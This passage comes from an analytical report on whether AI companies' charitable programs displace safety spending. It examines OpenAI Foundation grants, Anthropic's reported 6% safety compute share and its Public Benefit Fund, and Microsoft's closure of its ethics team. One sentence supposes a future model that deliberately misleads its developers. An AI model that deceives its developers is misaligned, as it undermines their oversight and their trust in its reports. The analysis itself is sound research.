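| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | 43% | Initial commitment, May 2026 |
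| Communities | $100 million | 17% | Three rounds, December 2025 to October 2026 |
| AI resilience | $130 million | 22% | Grants close to final in June 2026 |
| Total | $580 million | | |

The rows show money at different stages. Siddarth and Zaremba (2026), in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, set aside the $250 million for grants, partnerships and the Foundation's own work, so it is a budget, and some of it may not go to outside groups. The resilience figure is a minimum, since Zaremba wrote of "more than $130 million". The health and community categories also overlap. Five of the six organizations named in the Foundation's $9.5 million community round work on health, including Every Cure, which uses AI to match about 3,000 approved drugs against some 18,500 diseases.

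Excluding $40.5 million from 2025, the announcements in the table total about $540 million. That leaves about $460 million of the $1 billion approved in 2026 whose purpose is unknown. If the Foundation had not yet approved any of the jobs money, the unknown part would be about $710 million.

Therefore, $130 million, or 13% of the $1 billion, can be assigned to risk reduction, and even that relies on the Foundation's own label. The true share could be far higher, because roughly half of the money is unexplained and some or all of it might be for resilience. The share could also be lower, if one thinks some resilience grants don't count as risk reduction. Claims that the Foundation neglects risk, or puts it first, therefore depend on guesses about the unexplained half.

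Relabeling grants could greatly increase the Foundation's reported resilience spending without making any AI system safer. The Foundation runs its economic work as a separate program, but one of its job advertisements, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, lists "the future of the economy" among the resilience team's subjects. If the Foundation reported the jobs money under resilience, that total would rise from $130 million to $380 million.

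The community grants are easier to classify because they fund beneficial-AI programs, if they involve AI at all. In October 2026 the Foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, compared with $195,000 in the December 2025 round. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) includes examples such as JustFix, which is exploring tools to help renters in New York understand their rent records, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop, which wants to make its concert archive searchable. The Foundation lets recipients spend the money as they like and use any AI product or none, so some of it probably pays for ordinary charitable work.

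### Safer models or outside defences

The early OpenAI team thought that a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. Zaremba, a member of that team, now calls this "only one part of the puzzle" and compares AI to electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and building codes. The analogy fits many risks. It also widens what can count as work on AI risk to include safeguards that work regardless of what AI developers do, as a circuit breaker protects a house regardless of what the power company does.

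Of Zaremba's four areas, only AI model safety deals directly with whether models are truthful, reliable and under human control. Bio-resilience and cyber-resilience are mostly outside defences, meaning protections that work without changing any AI model. The cyber program, for instance, is meant for important institutions that cannot afford to defend themselves as large companies do. The fourth area, AI's impact on young people, falls between these two kinds of work. It begins with research on how children use AI, and the Foundation hopes the findings will shape how companies design their products. Until they do, this research is as hard to classify as studies of AI and jobs.

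Some details are public for one resilience grant, $17.2 million to the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The money goes to its Detection division, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. The division uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect a virus that isn't on any list of known threats. The grant is meant to cut the time between taking a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three. It will also pay for nasal swabbing in three more cities and for tests in which people try to get an engineered pathogen past the system.

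The detection work funded by SecureBio's grant is a good example of an outside defence. It would help against a natural pathogen or one designed with any company's model, but it would not make a model refuse to help design one. Faster detection is also a weak substitute for refusal, because it works only once people are infected. SecureBio has another division that tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risk, but the grant's terms bar that division from receiving the money. SecureBio says this protects the testers' independence, which seems right, but it also means that the best-documented resilience grant funds no work on models.

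The rest of the $130 million is harder to break down by area. Zaremba wrote in June that the Foundation would publish the grants soon, but its ten most recent posts in late November included no list of them. If SecureBio's grant is part of the $130 million, about $113 million remains for other biosecurity work, cybersecurity, young people and model safety. Dividing the full $130 million equally among the four areas would give model safety about $32 million, but there is no particular reason to expect an even split.

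Staffing suggests that the model safety program started late. The job advertisement was for a "founding grantmaker" who would find and investigate projects, recommend grants to the board, and report "for the moment" to the director of a different team. The health program, by contrast, was led from the start by Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. It announced its first $100 million within weeks. The Foundation could still have made some model safety grants without a dedicated officer, since Zaremba and others on the team know the field.

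### Whether the grants displace safety work

The Foundation's money comes from its shares, so if it cancelled its Alzheimer's grants, it would just have more shares, and OpenAI's safety teams would get nothing. The grants could slightly reduce OpenAI's cash, because an investor who buys $1 billion of shares from the Foundation might otherwise have bought new shares from OpenAI. But only a fraction of that $1 billion would have gone to safety, and even the whole amount is small next to OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026.

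The OpenAI Foundation's health and resilience grants are unlikely to compete with each other for money while approved grants are about 0.6% of its assets. Staffing looks like the tighter limit. In August 2026 the Foundation called its team "still small" and was recruiting for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations. The same few people process every program's grants, and the same board considers them, so a rush of health grants might delay model safety grants by some months. This delay should shrink as the Foundation hires.

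The Foundation also takes people from the company. Before Zaremba moved in March 2026, he led OpenAI's early robotics work and started the teams behind ChatGPT's personality and what became its reasoning models, according to the newsletter Sources. Most of that work is closer to capability research than to safety research, so his move probably did little harm to the company's safety work, and it put an experienced researcher in charge of grants on risk.

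Compute may connect the OpenAI Foundation to OpenAI more directly than money does. The Foundation's AI Resources team is meant to supply grantees with computing and access to models. One of its advertised roles involves managing the relationship with OpenAI and securing tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. If OpenAI supplied the tokens, grantees would use the same chips that OpenAI's customers and researchers want. For now, this would hardly count as charity displacing risk reduction, since the advertisement presents the team as a tool for AI resilience and safety groups are among the intended users. The team could complement spending on risk reduction if it gave outside researchers the computing they often lack.

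The Foundation can influence safety spending most through its control of OpenAI, whose budget is many times larger than the Foundation's own giving. Moving 1% of OpenAI's expected 2026 compute spending to safety would provide $500 million, almost four times the announced resilience grants. But the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. A safety measure that delayed OpenAI's products and lowered that price by 1% would cost the Foundation about $1.7 billion on paper, more than it approved in grants that year. The more the Foundation's programs depend on those shares, the more reason its board has to protect the price. Its charitable work could therefore lead to weaker safety, though there is no public sign that the board has ever reasoned this way, and the pause in August 2026 suggests that OpenAI will accept some delay.

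Grants for social benefit and grants for risk reduction rose together. Between 2025 and 2026, the announced sums for health, jobs and communities went from $40.5 million to about $410 million, and those for resilience went from almost nothing to at least $130 million. The restructuring explains both increases, because the Foundation could not have afforded either on that scale before it.

### Whether the grants eased the restructuring

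Opposition to the restructuring began after OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman in late 2023 and the company started to consider structures that would weaken the nonprofit's control. Charities, civil-rights groups, labour advocates and foundations formed a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI, which has grown to more than 60 organizations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that they worried about governance and about whether assets built up for the public's benefit would continue to serve the public. Someone with those worries could easily suspect that the grants were meant to make the deal easier to approve, or to give nonprofits a reason to keep quiet about it.

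The order of events gives the suspicion some support. OpenAI promised $50 million to nonprofits in July 2025, while it was still negotiating with regulators, and opened the People-First AI Fund in September. It completed the restructuring on October 28, after yearlong reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the Foundation announced the recipients in December. Nearly 3,000 organizations applied. Many were probably hoping for a grant while the attorneys general were still deciding, which gave them some reason not to criticize OpenAI. More than nine in ten applicants received nothing in the first round, so many more groups probably had this incentive than received grants.

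The order also fits a more innocent explanation. OpenAI had asked a temporary advisory board, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, how its nonprofit should operate. The board recommended greatly increasing the nonprofit's resources and consulting communities extensively, Beaty writes, and the fund followed from that advice. The advice gives the fund a purpose other than winning approval, though it is not independent proof of OpenAI's motives, because OpenAI chose the advisers.

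The $50 million probably did little to sway the attorneys general, since the shares at issue were worth $130 billion. The $25 billion promise is more likely to have influenced them. It was 500 times larger, came in the same month as the deal, and had no timetable, so it required no immediate spending. Even so, the Foundation is a charity and would have had to use its wealth for charitable ends anyway, so the promise mainly settled which causes would benefit. The reviews ended with the nonprofit still in control and with commitments on governance, which the OpenAI Foundation says the attorneys general helped to strengthen. This outcome seems more like the result of bargaining over the structure than approval in return for gifts.

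The coalition kept up its criticism after the grants went out, so the grants did not silence the most committed opponents. But groups that join a campaign are the least likely to hold back criticism in the hope of a grant. Any softening would be among groups that never joined, and they could be silent for many other reasons.

Community groups funded by the Foundation receive unrestricted money and need not use OpenAI's products. SecureBio says its grant puts no limits on what any part of the organization may research, publish or say, including about OpenAI's models. These terms don't require recipients to promote OpenAI, which rules out the crudest kind of influence. They do less to stop recipients from trying to please OpenAI in the hope of another grant, especially since unrestricted money is the kind nonprofits most want to keep. Few groups have received a second grant so far, and most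 of the 163 recipients in 2026 were new to the fund. This turnover weakens the incentive to please OpenAI after a first grant, but it also spreads the grants across more groups, about 350 over the two years.

The Foundation's grant recipients include local newsrooms. Journalism was one of the 2026 fund's three priorities, and one recipient, the Colorado News Collaborative, connects 200 news organizations. Unlike a legal aid office or a jazz school, a newsroom reports on AI companies as part of its job. A reasonable test of whether the money has affected coverage of OpenAI would be to compare the recipients' coverage before and after the grants with that of applicants the Foundation turned down.

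Proof that the grants softened nonprofits' opposition in 2025 would not be enough to show that they displaced safety spending. A critic would also need to argue that firmer opposition would have produced a different deal, and that OpenAI would have spent more on safety under it. The coalition, though, was mainly concerned with control and charitable assets. A more independent nonprofit might well have demanded more safety spending, but it might instead have sought a larger payment for charity, which would have left the company's safety budget unchanged.

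## Anthropic's safety share and its public-benefit programs

Anthropic has no grant-making nonprofit parent. It runs its safety research, biomedical research and discounts for charities inside one company, so they could compete for resources more directly than the OpenAI Foundation's grants compete with OpenAI's safety teams. Anthropic has also published the share of research compute that its safety work actually received, a kind of figure that was missing from the dispute over Superalignment.

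### What the 6% counts

Anthropic's safety share was about 6% for the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. The company released the figure that September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. Companies that agreed to slow down would want to check on one another, and Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed agreements that might reserve some compute for safety work or limit the compute available to AI research agents.

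Anthropic calculated the 6% itself, leaving out the chips that serve customers. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic called the figure conservative because it excludes work that advances both capability and safety, as well as the separate compute that runs the company's safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse.

The 6% figure for safety's share of research compute excludes work that also has a commercial purpose, such as training a model to follow instructions more accurately, which makes it both safer and easier to sell. Including such work could raise the share substantially, to 16% if it took 10% of research compute (an invented figure). Anthropic would presumably have done most of it for commercial reasons anyway, so the narrower count seems better for judging how much it spends on safety for its own sake.

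Anthropic's 6% covers research but excludes the classifiers. OpenAI's 20% covers monitoring and no research, and it is a share of the computing that OpenAI monitors. Because the companies measured different activities against different totals, the figures don't show that OpenAI devotes three times as much to safety as Anthropic.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. EconoTimes interprets it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, and 凤凰网 as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. If 凤凰网 is right, safety work devoted a larger share of its compute to AI-driven research than other work did. AI-driven research could also have taken at most half of all research compute, because 12% of anything larger would exceed safety's 6% share of the total.

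One week is a small sample because safety's share of research compute changes when large training runs start or stop, even if the amount of compute used for safety stays the same. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of research compute. If Anthropic starts a training run on 50 units that had been serving customers, safety's share drops to 4%. If instead a run that was using 40 of the 100 units ends, and those chips go to serving customers, the share rises to 10%. A yearly average would smooth out these changes, and a series of weekly figures would show whether the July week was typical.

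Outsiders also have to trust the sorting for now. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organizations check figures like this one, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The public may still learn little from these checks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the outside evaluators found most informative.

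### From research compute to total effort

Safety research's share of Anthropic's total compute depends on how much of that compute goes to research. If research takes 68%, which is an assumed figure and not a disclosed one, safety research would take 6% of that 68%, or about 4% of all compute.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact share of compute assumed to go to research. In Gan's reference case, capability and safety research together take 55% of compute, which would put safety at 3.3% of the total. Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure for a company that is not slowing down gives 66% to capability research alone, so 68% for all research isn't unreasonably high. Safety would reach 5% of all compute only if research took 83%.

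None of this shows how much Anthropic spends on safety. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives outside estimates of the total compute Anthropic uses for research, training and customers. Multiplying such an estimate by 4% would give a rough amount of safety compute, but the error in the assumed 68% would carry over.

The compute share also leaves out salaries, which probably matter more for safety than for capability research, which needs more compute. If safety had 20% of the research staff and 6% of the research compute, and a quarter of all research money went to staff and the rest to compute, safety would get 9.5% of the money, more than one and a half times its share of compute. Those staffing figures are made up, but if safety work uses unusually little compute, its share of compute is fairly sure to understate its share of spending.

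### Safety as part of the business

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development costs but not to divide them between safety and other work, so investors can learn what it spends on safety only if it volunteers the figure.

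Anthropic would find it hard to divide the total even if it were willing to, because it regards safety as partly commercial. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps safety research, applied biomedical research, and discounts on Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions within the company because they all have "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. An older Anthropic statement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, calls public benefit and commercial success "often strongly synergistic".

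Business customers are the most obvious source of that value. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its records wants an agent that doesn't invent figures and that strangers can't trick into leaking the records. Research that makes Claude more dependable in these ways helps to sell it, and Anthropic would have reason to pay for the research even if its leaders cared only about revenue. The argument is weaker for work on dangers that customers have not yet faced, such as a future model that deliberately misleads its developers, because a bank will not pay extra this year for protection against them.

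The 6% figure combines two parts of the safety budget that are not equally exposed to displacement. The commercial part supports sales, so a charity program could hardly displace it. The other part depends on what the leaders want and what outsiders demand, so a competing good cause or a better public image could shrink it.

A prospectus is also a poor guide to a company's willingness to lose money on safety, since it is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and was playing down the danger as well. He read the relevant parts of the prospectus closely but skipped much of the rest. If he is right, the company may spend more on non-commercial safety work than the prospectus suggests.

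### What Anthropic gives, and in what units

Anthropic's public-benefit commitments come in several forms. The last row of the table gives its safety research for comparison.

| Activity | What Anthropic provides | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI and jobs | $200 million committed | Dollars |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of its shares, more if the company grows | Shares |
| Matching of employees' donations | Shares alongside those that employees pledge | Shares |
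| Nonprofits and scientific institutions | Discounts on Claude | Price reductions |
| Applied biomedical research | Work inside the company | Staff time and compute |
| Safety research | About 6% of research compute, July 13–20, 2026 | Share of compute |

The last row's units differ from those in every other row. Studies of job losses belong in neither the safety total nor the beneficial-AI total, but Anthropic says the $200 million is for "studying and addressing" the problem, so some of it may go toward helping workers.

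By a rough estimate, Anthropic may spend as much on compute for safety research every three months as it has committed in total to research on jobs. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies adjusted costs of about $15 billion. If a third of that paid for compute, and safety research used 4% of the compute, safety compute cost about $200 million that quarter. If compute was more than a third of costs, which seems likely, spending on safety would be even higher relative to the commitment to research on jobs.

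The $200 million could hardly have reduced the safety budget. It is a little over one day of third-quarter revenue and about 0.15% of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. A company with that much cash can pay for both, so if Anthropic has underfunded safety research, it must have done so for some other reason.

Chips are scarcer than cash, so every discounted answer for a charity uses capacity that someone else wanted, most likely a paying customer. The discount is also a poor measure of what Anthropic gives up. If a charity pays half price and would not have bought Claude at full price, Anthropic has lost no sale to that charity, but it has used the same chips as it would for a full-price customer.

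Safety work could also take resources from charitable users. Gan's paper compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, it is better to take compute from customers when completing frontier AI would greatly improve the services they get later. If the improvement is below a certain threshold, it makes sense to take compute from capability research as well. Gan doesn't treat charities separately, but a company that cut its customers' compute to make room for safety would have a commercial reason to start with those who pay least.

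Safeguards can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei lists among the achievements that Claude designed new protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a target as many medicines do. This usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. Skill in biology also makes a model worth misusing, and Dario Amodei says Anthropic keeps very strong biological safeguards, at a real commercial cost, after worrying test results and actual attempts at misuse. Filters that strict probably turn away some honest biologists, so more safety spending in this field may well mean somewhat less benefit.

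Other projects create no such conflict. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee had Claude turn clinic registers into dashboards. The dashboards showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases, and that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating that gap. Work like this needs little compute and no dangerous knowledge, and the resources it uses would probably have been of little use to safety researchers.

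### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced its largest and newest commitment, which would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. For every $100 billion that the company is worth, that is $5 billion, or 25 times the money for research on jobs. The board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the value rose 50% from the baseline, the stake could grow from 5% to 7%, and its worth would slightly more than double.

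Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Safety research stays in the company. This division looks sensible, but the fund could grow without any increase in safety research. If Anthropic's value rose sharply, the formula's 2% steps could add shares for public benefit, but no comparable formula ties safety research to the company's growth.

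Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company. It chose this form over a registered charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. OpenAI has nearly the opposite arrangement, in which the nonprofit controls the business. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, which would be the most direct way for the gift to influence safety law.

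Anthropic has also said that roughly 20% of its stock would go to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). This larger figure appears to include the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth and the matching program, in which about half of employees take part. Much of it is therefore personal giving, which can't be counted as either safety or public-benefit spending by the company until the donors choose between AI safety, malaria or any other cause.

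### One mission behind both

Safety and shared benefits are both pillars of Anthropic's benefit report, and both serve the purpose in its charter, which directors have a legal duty to weigh against profit. This is Anthropic's best case for complementarity, because it makes the company more likely than an ordinary one to pay for both.

But two activities that share a purpose can also compete for funding. The duty to balance sets no minimum for either one, so a board could plausibly satisfy it by funding a generous health program while spending little on safety. Anthropic would need a separate commitment on safety to rule that out.

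Anthropic's governance partly protects its safety share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. Its members are meant to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees may defend the mission as a whole without specifically defending the safety share.

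### What the critics object to

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main safety commitment was its responsible scaling policy. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, said that under the old version, the company would stop building its tools if it believed their capabilities had outgrown its ability to control them. In the revised policy, Anthropic set out safety measures but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also added regular risk reports and a safety roadmap, whose goals are public targets and "not hard commitments".

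TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), a brief news summary, described the change more harshly. It reported that Anthropic could now release models it considered dangerous if competitors had released comparable ones first. Dario Amodei has defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. Either way, the reasons concern competitors and the absence of federal rules. The Public Benefit Fund came eight months later, so it cannot have caused the change. The critics do not blame Anthropic's health work or its discounts.

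The episode exposes a gap in the 6% figure, which counts safety compute but not the revenue lost by keeping a promise to stop. Such a promise costs nothing until the company has to keep it, and then it could cost more than every safety team combined. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue was about $180 million a day, so a month's delay to a model that would have brought in a tenth of that would cost more than $500 million. Anthropic could therefore have raised its safety share in the same year that it gave up its most expensive safety commitment.

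In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers complained that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and they also cited the abandoned pause commitments. This, too, is an objection to capability research, and cancelling all of Anthropic's charitable programs would not address it.

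CA23 (2026) makes a related objection in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong. According to CA23, Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to do alignment research. The 6% safety share in July 2026 would then be part of the plan, with heavy safety spending to follow. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to last less than a month, and so doubts that this spending will happen. Gan's model provides another reason to give safety research compute early. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, early safety work using compute diverted from customers cuts that chance to 51%. These numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions about how fast safety researchers learn.

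The fund entered the argument about safety once, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, brought it up. In October, Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies, published nine criticisms of Anthropic, none of them about charity. They covered, among other things, its $500 billion in compute deals, the revised scaling policy and a draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes Amodei's reply, which listed things Anthropic had done that were good for safety and commercially costly. Most of the items fit that description, such as the biological safeguards and a delay in releasing a model called Mythos, but the list also included the gift of 5% of the company's stock.

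The gift is costly, and it is fair evidence that Anthropic will give up money for its mission. But it isn't a safety measure, and using it to answer criticism about safety comes close to what critics mean by attention laundering. There is little sign that this worked. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's nine points better, including the draft bill, and the statement calling the company unsafe followed within a month.

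## Microsoft, Google and Meta: charitable AI programs and cut ethics teams

Microsoft, Google and Meta were running charitable AI programs years before Anthropic had shares to donate. Each later closed or broke up a team that examined its products for possible harm, so several cuts can be compared with the growth of the programs. These teams mostly did product ethics, asking before a launch whom a feature might hurt and how to change it. Such work is closer to an operational safeguard than to the OpenAI Superalignment team's research on controlling superintelligence, and a company can easily cut one kind of work while expanding the other.

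### Microsoft's programs and teams

Microsoft uses the term "responsible AI" for its work on risk, which includes fairness and privacy as well as safety.

| Date | Beneficial-AI programs | Responsible-AI staffing |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI for Earth: $2 million in July, then $50 million over five years | Aether research committee set up |
| 2018 | AI for Humanitarian Action: $40 million over five years | AI Red Team set up to attack Microsoft's own systems |
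| 2019 | | Office of Responsible AI set up |
| 2020 | AI for Health: $40 million over five years | Ethics and society team at its largest, about 30 people |
| October 2022 | | Ethics and society team cut to about seven |
| March 2023 | | Ethics and society team closed |
| July–December 2023 | | All responsible-AI staff: from 350 to over 400 |
| July 2025 | Elevate: over $4 billion in five years | |
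| March 2026 | Over $5 billion for nonprofits expected within a year | |

Microsoft's first programs gave away very little money. AI for Earth began in July 2017 with $2 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft pledges $50M more to its ‘AI for Earth’ climate change program* (2017). By that December Microsoft had awarded more than 35 grants, which its *AI for Earth can be a game-changer for our planet* (2017) described as access to its Azure cloud service and AI technology. The next year's humanitarian program brought the AI for Good total to $115 million, and Microsoft's *Using AI to help save lives* (2018) announced a new team of data scientists to work on these projects. AI for Health raised the total to $165 million. Microsoft said that program would provide AI tools, cloud computing, help from its data scientists and "select cash grants", which suggests that cash was the exception.

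Spread over five years, the $165 million stated value of Microsoft's charitable AI programs is $33 million a year. Assuming each member of the ethics and society team cost $300,000 a year, the full team of 30 cost $9 million a year. At their stated value, the programs were therefore more than three times the size of the team's whole budget. The programs at OpenAI and Anthropic were too small to explain a large gap in safety spending, but size doesn't rule out displacement at Microsoft, so the case against it has to rest on what happened to the team.

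### Why Microsoft closed its ethics and society team

The ethics and society team showed product designers how to apply the general principles from the Office of Responsible AI. Its engineers, designers and philosophers also invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause. In 2022 the team wrote a memo on Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They had found that a prompt with little more than an artist's name could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own, and they proposed blocking the names of living artists. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking those names, while the company said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns.

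This work was valuable, but it had little to do with catastrophic risk. Microsoft's decision to end it is evidence about how the company treats warnings that might delay a product, but much weaker evidence about research on models that deceive their developers or help someone make a weapon.

Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the October 2022 cut. In it, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed", and that much of the team would move to other parts of the organization as a result. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He also said that the team was "evolving", with more of the work passing to the groups that built the products. Five months later, Microsoft eliminated the remaining positions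 in layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

An executive explaining a decision in private to the people it affects has less reason than a spokesperson to make it sound better. The explanation also fits the money at stake. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, enough to cover the whole five-year AI for Good commitment in about a month. The shift to products explains the loss of most of the team in October. The layoffs explain when Microsoft finally closed the team, but not why it chose these seven people. Employees thought Microsoft's leaders had lost interest in the team's kind of long-term thinking.

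There is no comparable evidence that charitable programs caused the cut. The ethics and society team sat in Microsoft's AI organization, whereas in 2018 the company had placed its AI for Good data scientists in the division for corporate, external and legal affairs. Money saved by ending a grant would not automatically have gone to the ethics team's salaries. The last big AI for Good announcement before the cut was AI for Health, almost three years earlier, and Elevate came more than two years after the cut. Charitable spending could have risen in between without an announcement, but nobody in Platformer's account mentions an increase.

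Staff do not seem to have moved into the charitable programs either. Most of those who left the team in October 2022 stayed at Microsoft, and Montgomery spoke of putting the team's energy into product groups. Platformer did not report where each person went, so one or two may have gone to AI for Good. Most of Elevate's roughly 300 employees presumably came from its predecessors, Microsoft Philanthropies and a group that sold technology to nonprofits.

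Elevate has attracted a different suspicion because Microsoft announced it a week after a round of job cuts. The Spokesman-Review's *A week after layoffs linked to AI cost, Microsoft pledges $4B* reported that layoffs over two months had affected 15,000 employees. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI replacing workers was not the "predominant factor". According to the newspaper, the company's investment in AI was a likelier cause, since Microsoft had spent $80 billion on data centers since July 2024. Spread evenly over five years, the Elevate pledge would be $800 million a year, or 1% of that data center spending. A promise to train people for an economy with AI may well have softened the news about layoffs. But the complaint was about jobs, and Microsoft could have satisfied it without spending more on safety.

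### Microsoft's count of its remaining staff

Microsoft responded to criticism of the closure by saying that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, though it gave no figures at the time. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, took the statement to mean that the product teams now had enough people to put the principles into practice without a central team.

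Microsoft reported in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (May 2024) that the number of people working on responsible AI rose 16.6% in the second half of 2023, from 350 to more than 400. More than half of them did this work full-time. The seven people who lost their positions in March 2023 would have been 2% of the 350, and the team at its largest about 9%. The claim that Microsoft still had a substantial responsible AI staff after the closure is therefore right.

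It is harder to say whether that staff grew enough to replace the team, because the count starts after the team had gone. The increase from July to December 2023 doesn't show how many people did such work before October 2022. It also doesn't show what kind of work they did, which matters because someone who attacks models to find security flaws does not replace a designer who considers how an image generator will affect illustrators.

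Some of the increase may also come from changes in job descriptions. A rise of 16.6% from 350 is about 58 people. Microsoft had more than 140 "Responsible AI Champions", employees in engineering and other groups who help colleagues follow the company's rules, and more than 50 of them joined in 2023. Microsoft attributed the growth partly to new champions and partly to full-time employees working on red teaming, launch checks and central systems. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the additions included existing employees as well as new hires. An engineer who becomes a champion for a few hours a week raises the count by one but adds only a small fraction of a full-time job.

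The Center for AI Policy, a group critical of Microsoft, used the count to estimate the share of the company's AI staff working on responsible AI. Its *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) assumes that the 400 people did the work of 300 full-time employees and divides by an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023, which gives about 4%. The group called this an upper limit because the number of AI employees had probably grown by the time of the count. With 200 full-time equivalents, the share would be under 3%. Both figures include everything Microsoft calls responsible AI, so the share working on severe risks must be smaller.

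Microsoft listed the staff count among the key takeaways of its 2024 report but not of the next two. The governance chapter of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes new roles, such as a "Division Lead" who runs the process in each part of the company. The main figures in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) are for completed work. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. It also examined more than 450 "sensitive uses", such as systems that help decide who gets health care first, out of about 1,900 it has handled since 2019. Its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations, 50% more than the year before.

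More reviews could mean more reviewers or less time for each review. Microsoft has simplified the process so that employees answer a few factual questions and software directs them to the rules that apply. This may be a sensible way to save experts' time for hard cases, but it means nobody can convert the number of reviews into staff or money.

The subject of the work has also changed. In February 2025 Microsoft published a framework for advanced models whose abilities could threaten national security or public safety, and in 2026 it added more detail on how it tracks loss of control. Over the past year it worked with eight outside firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft may therefore do more work on catastrophic risk now than when the ethics and society team was at full strength. The public figures are not enough to tell whether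 it does more or less work on product ethics.

### What a donated product costs

Microsoft's charitable spending is hard to compare with its safety staff, mainly because in-kind donations are hard to value. When it announced Elevate, Microsoft (2025) promised to donate more than $4 billion "in cash and AI and cloud technology" over five years but did not say how much would be cash. The company repeated the pledge in its later impact summary, again without giving the split.

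Suppose a year's use of an AI service has a list price of $100, a charity pays $25, and serving the charity costs Microsoft $15 in electricity, support and wear on equipment. Microsoft could report a $75 discount. If the charity would otherwise have paid full price, Microsoft has given up $75. If the charity would otherwise have bought nothing and the computers had spare capacity, Microsoft has made a $10 profit. If the computers were full and a customer paying $100 had to wait, the cost is $75 again. This last case is more common with AI, which needs scarce chips, than with the software Microsoft used to donate, since an extra copy of a word processor costs almost nothing to provide.

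These differences could change Microsoft's actual spending on the Elevate pledge by a factor of almost three. If a tenth of the $4 billion is cash and the technology costs Microsoft 20% of its list price, the company will spend about $1.1 billion over five years. If half is cash and the technology costs 60% of list price, it will spend $3.2 billion. Both sets of percentages are invented, but neither is unreasonable.

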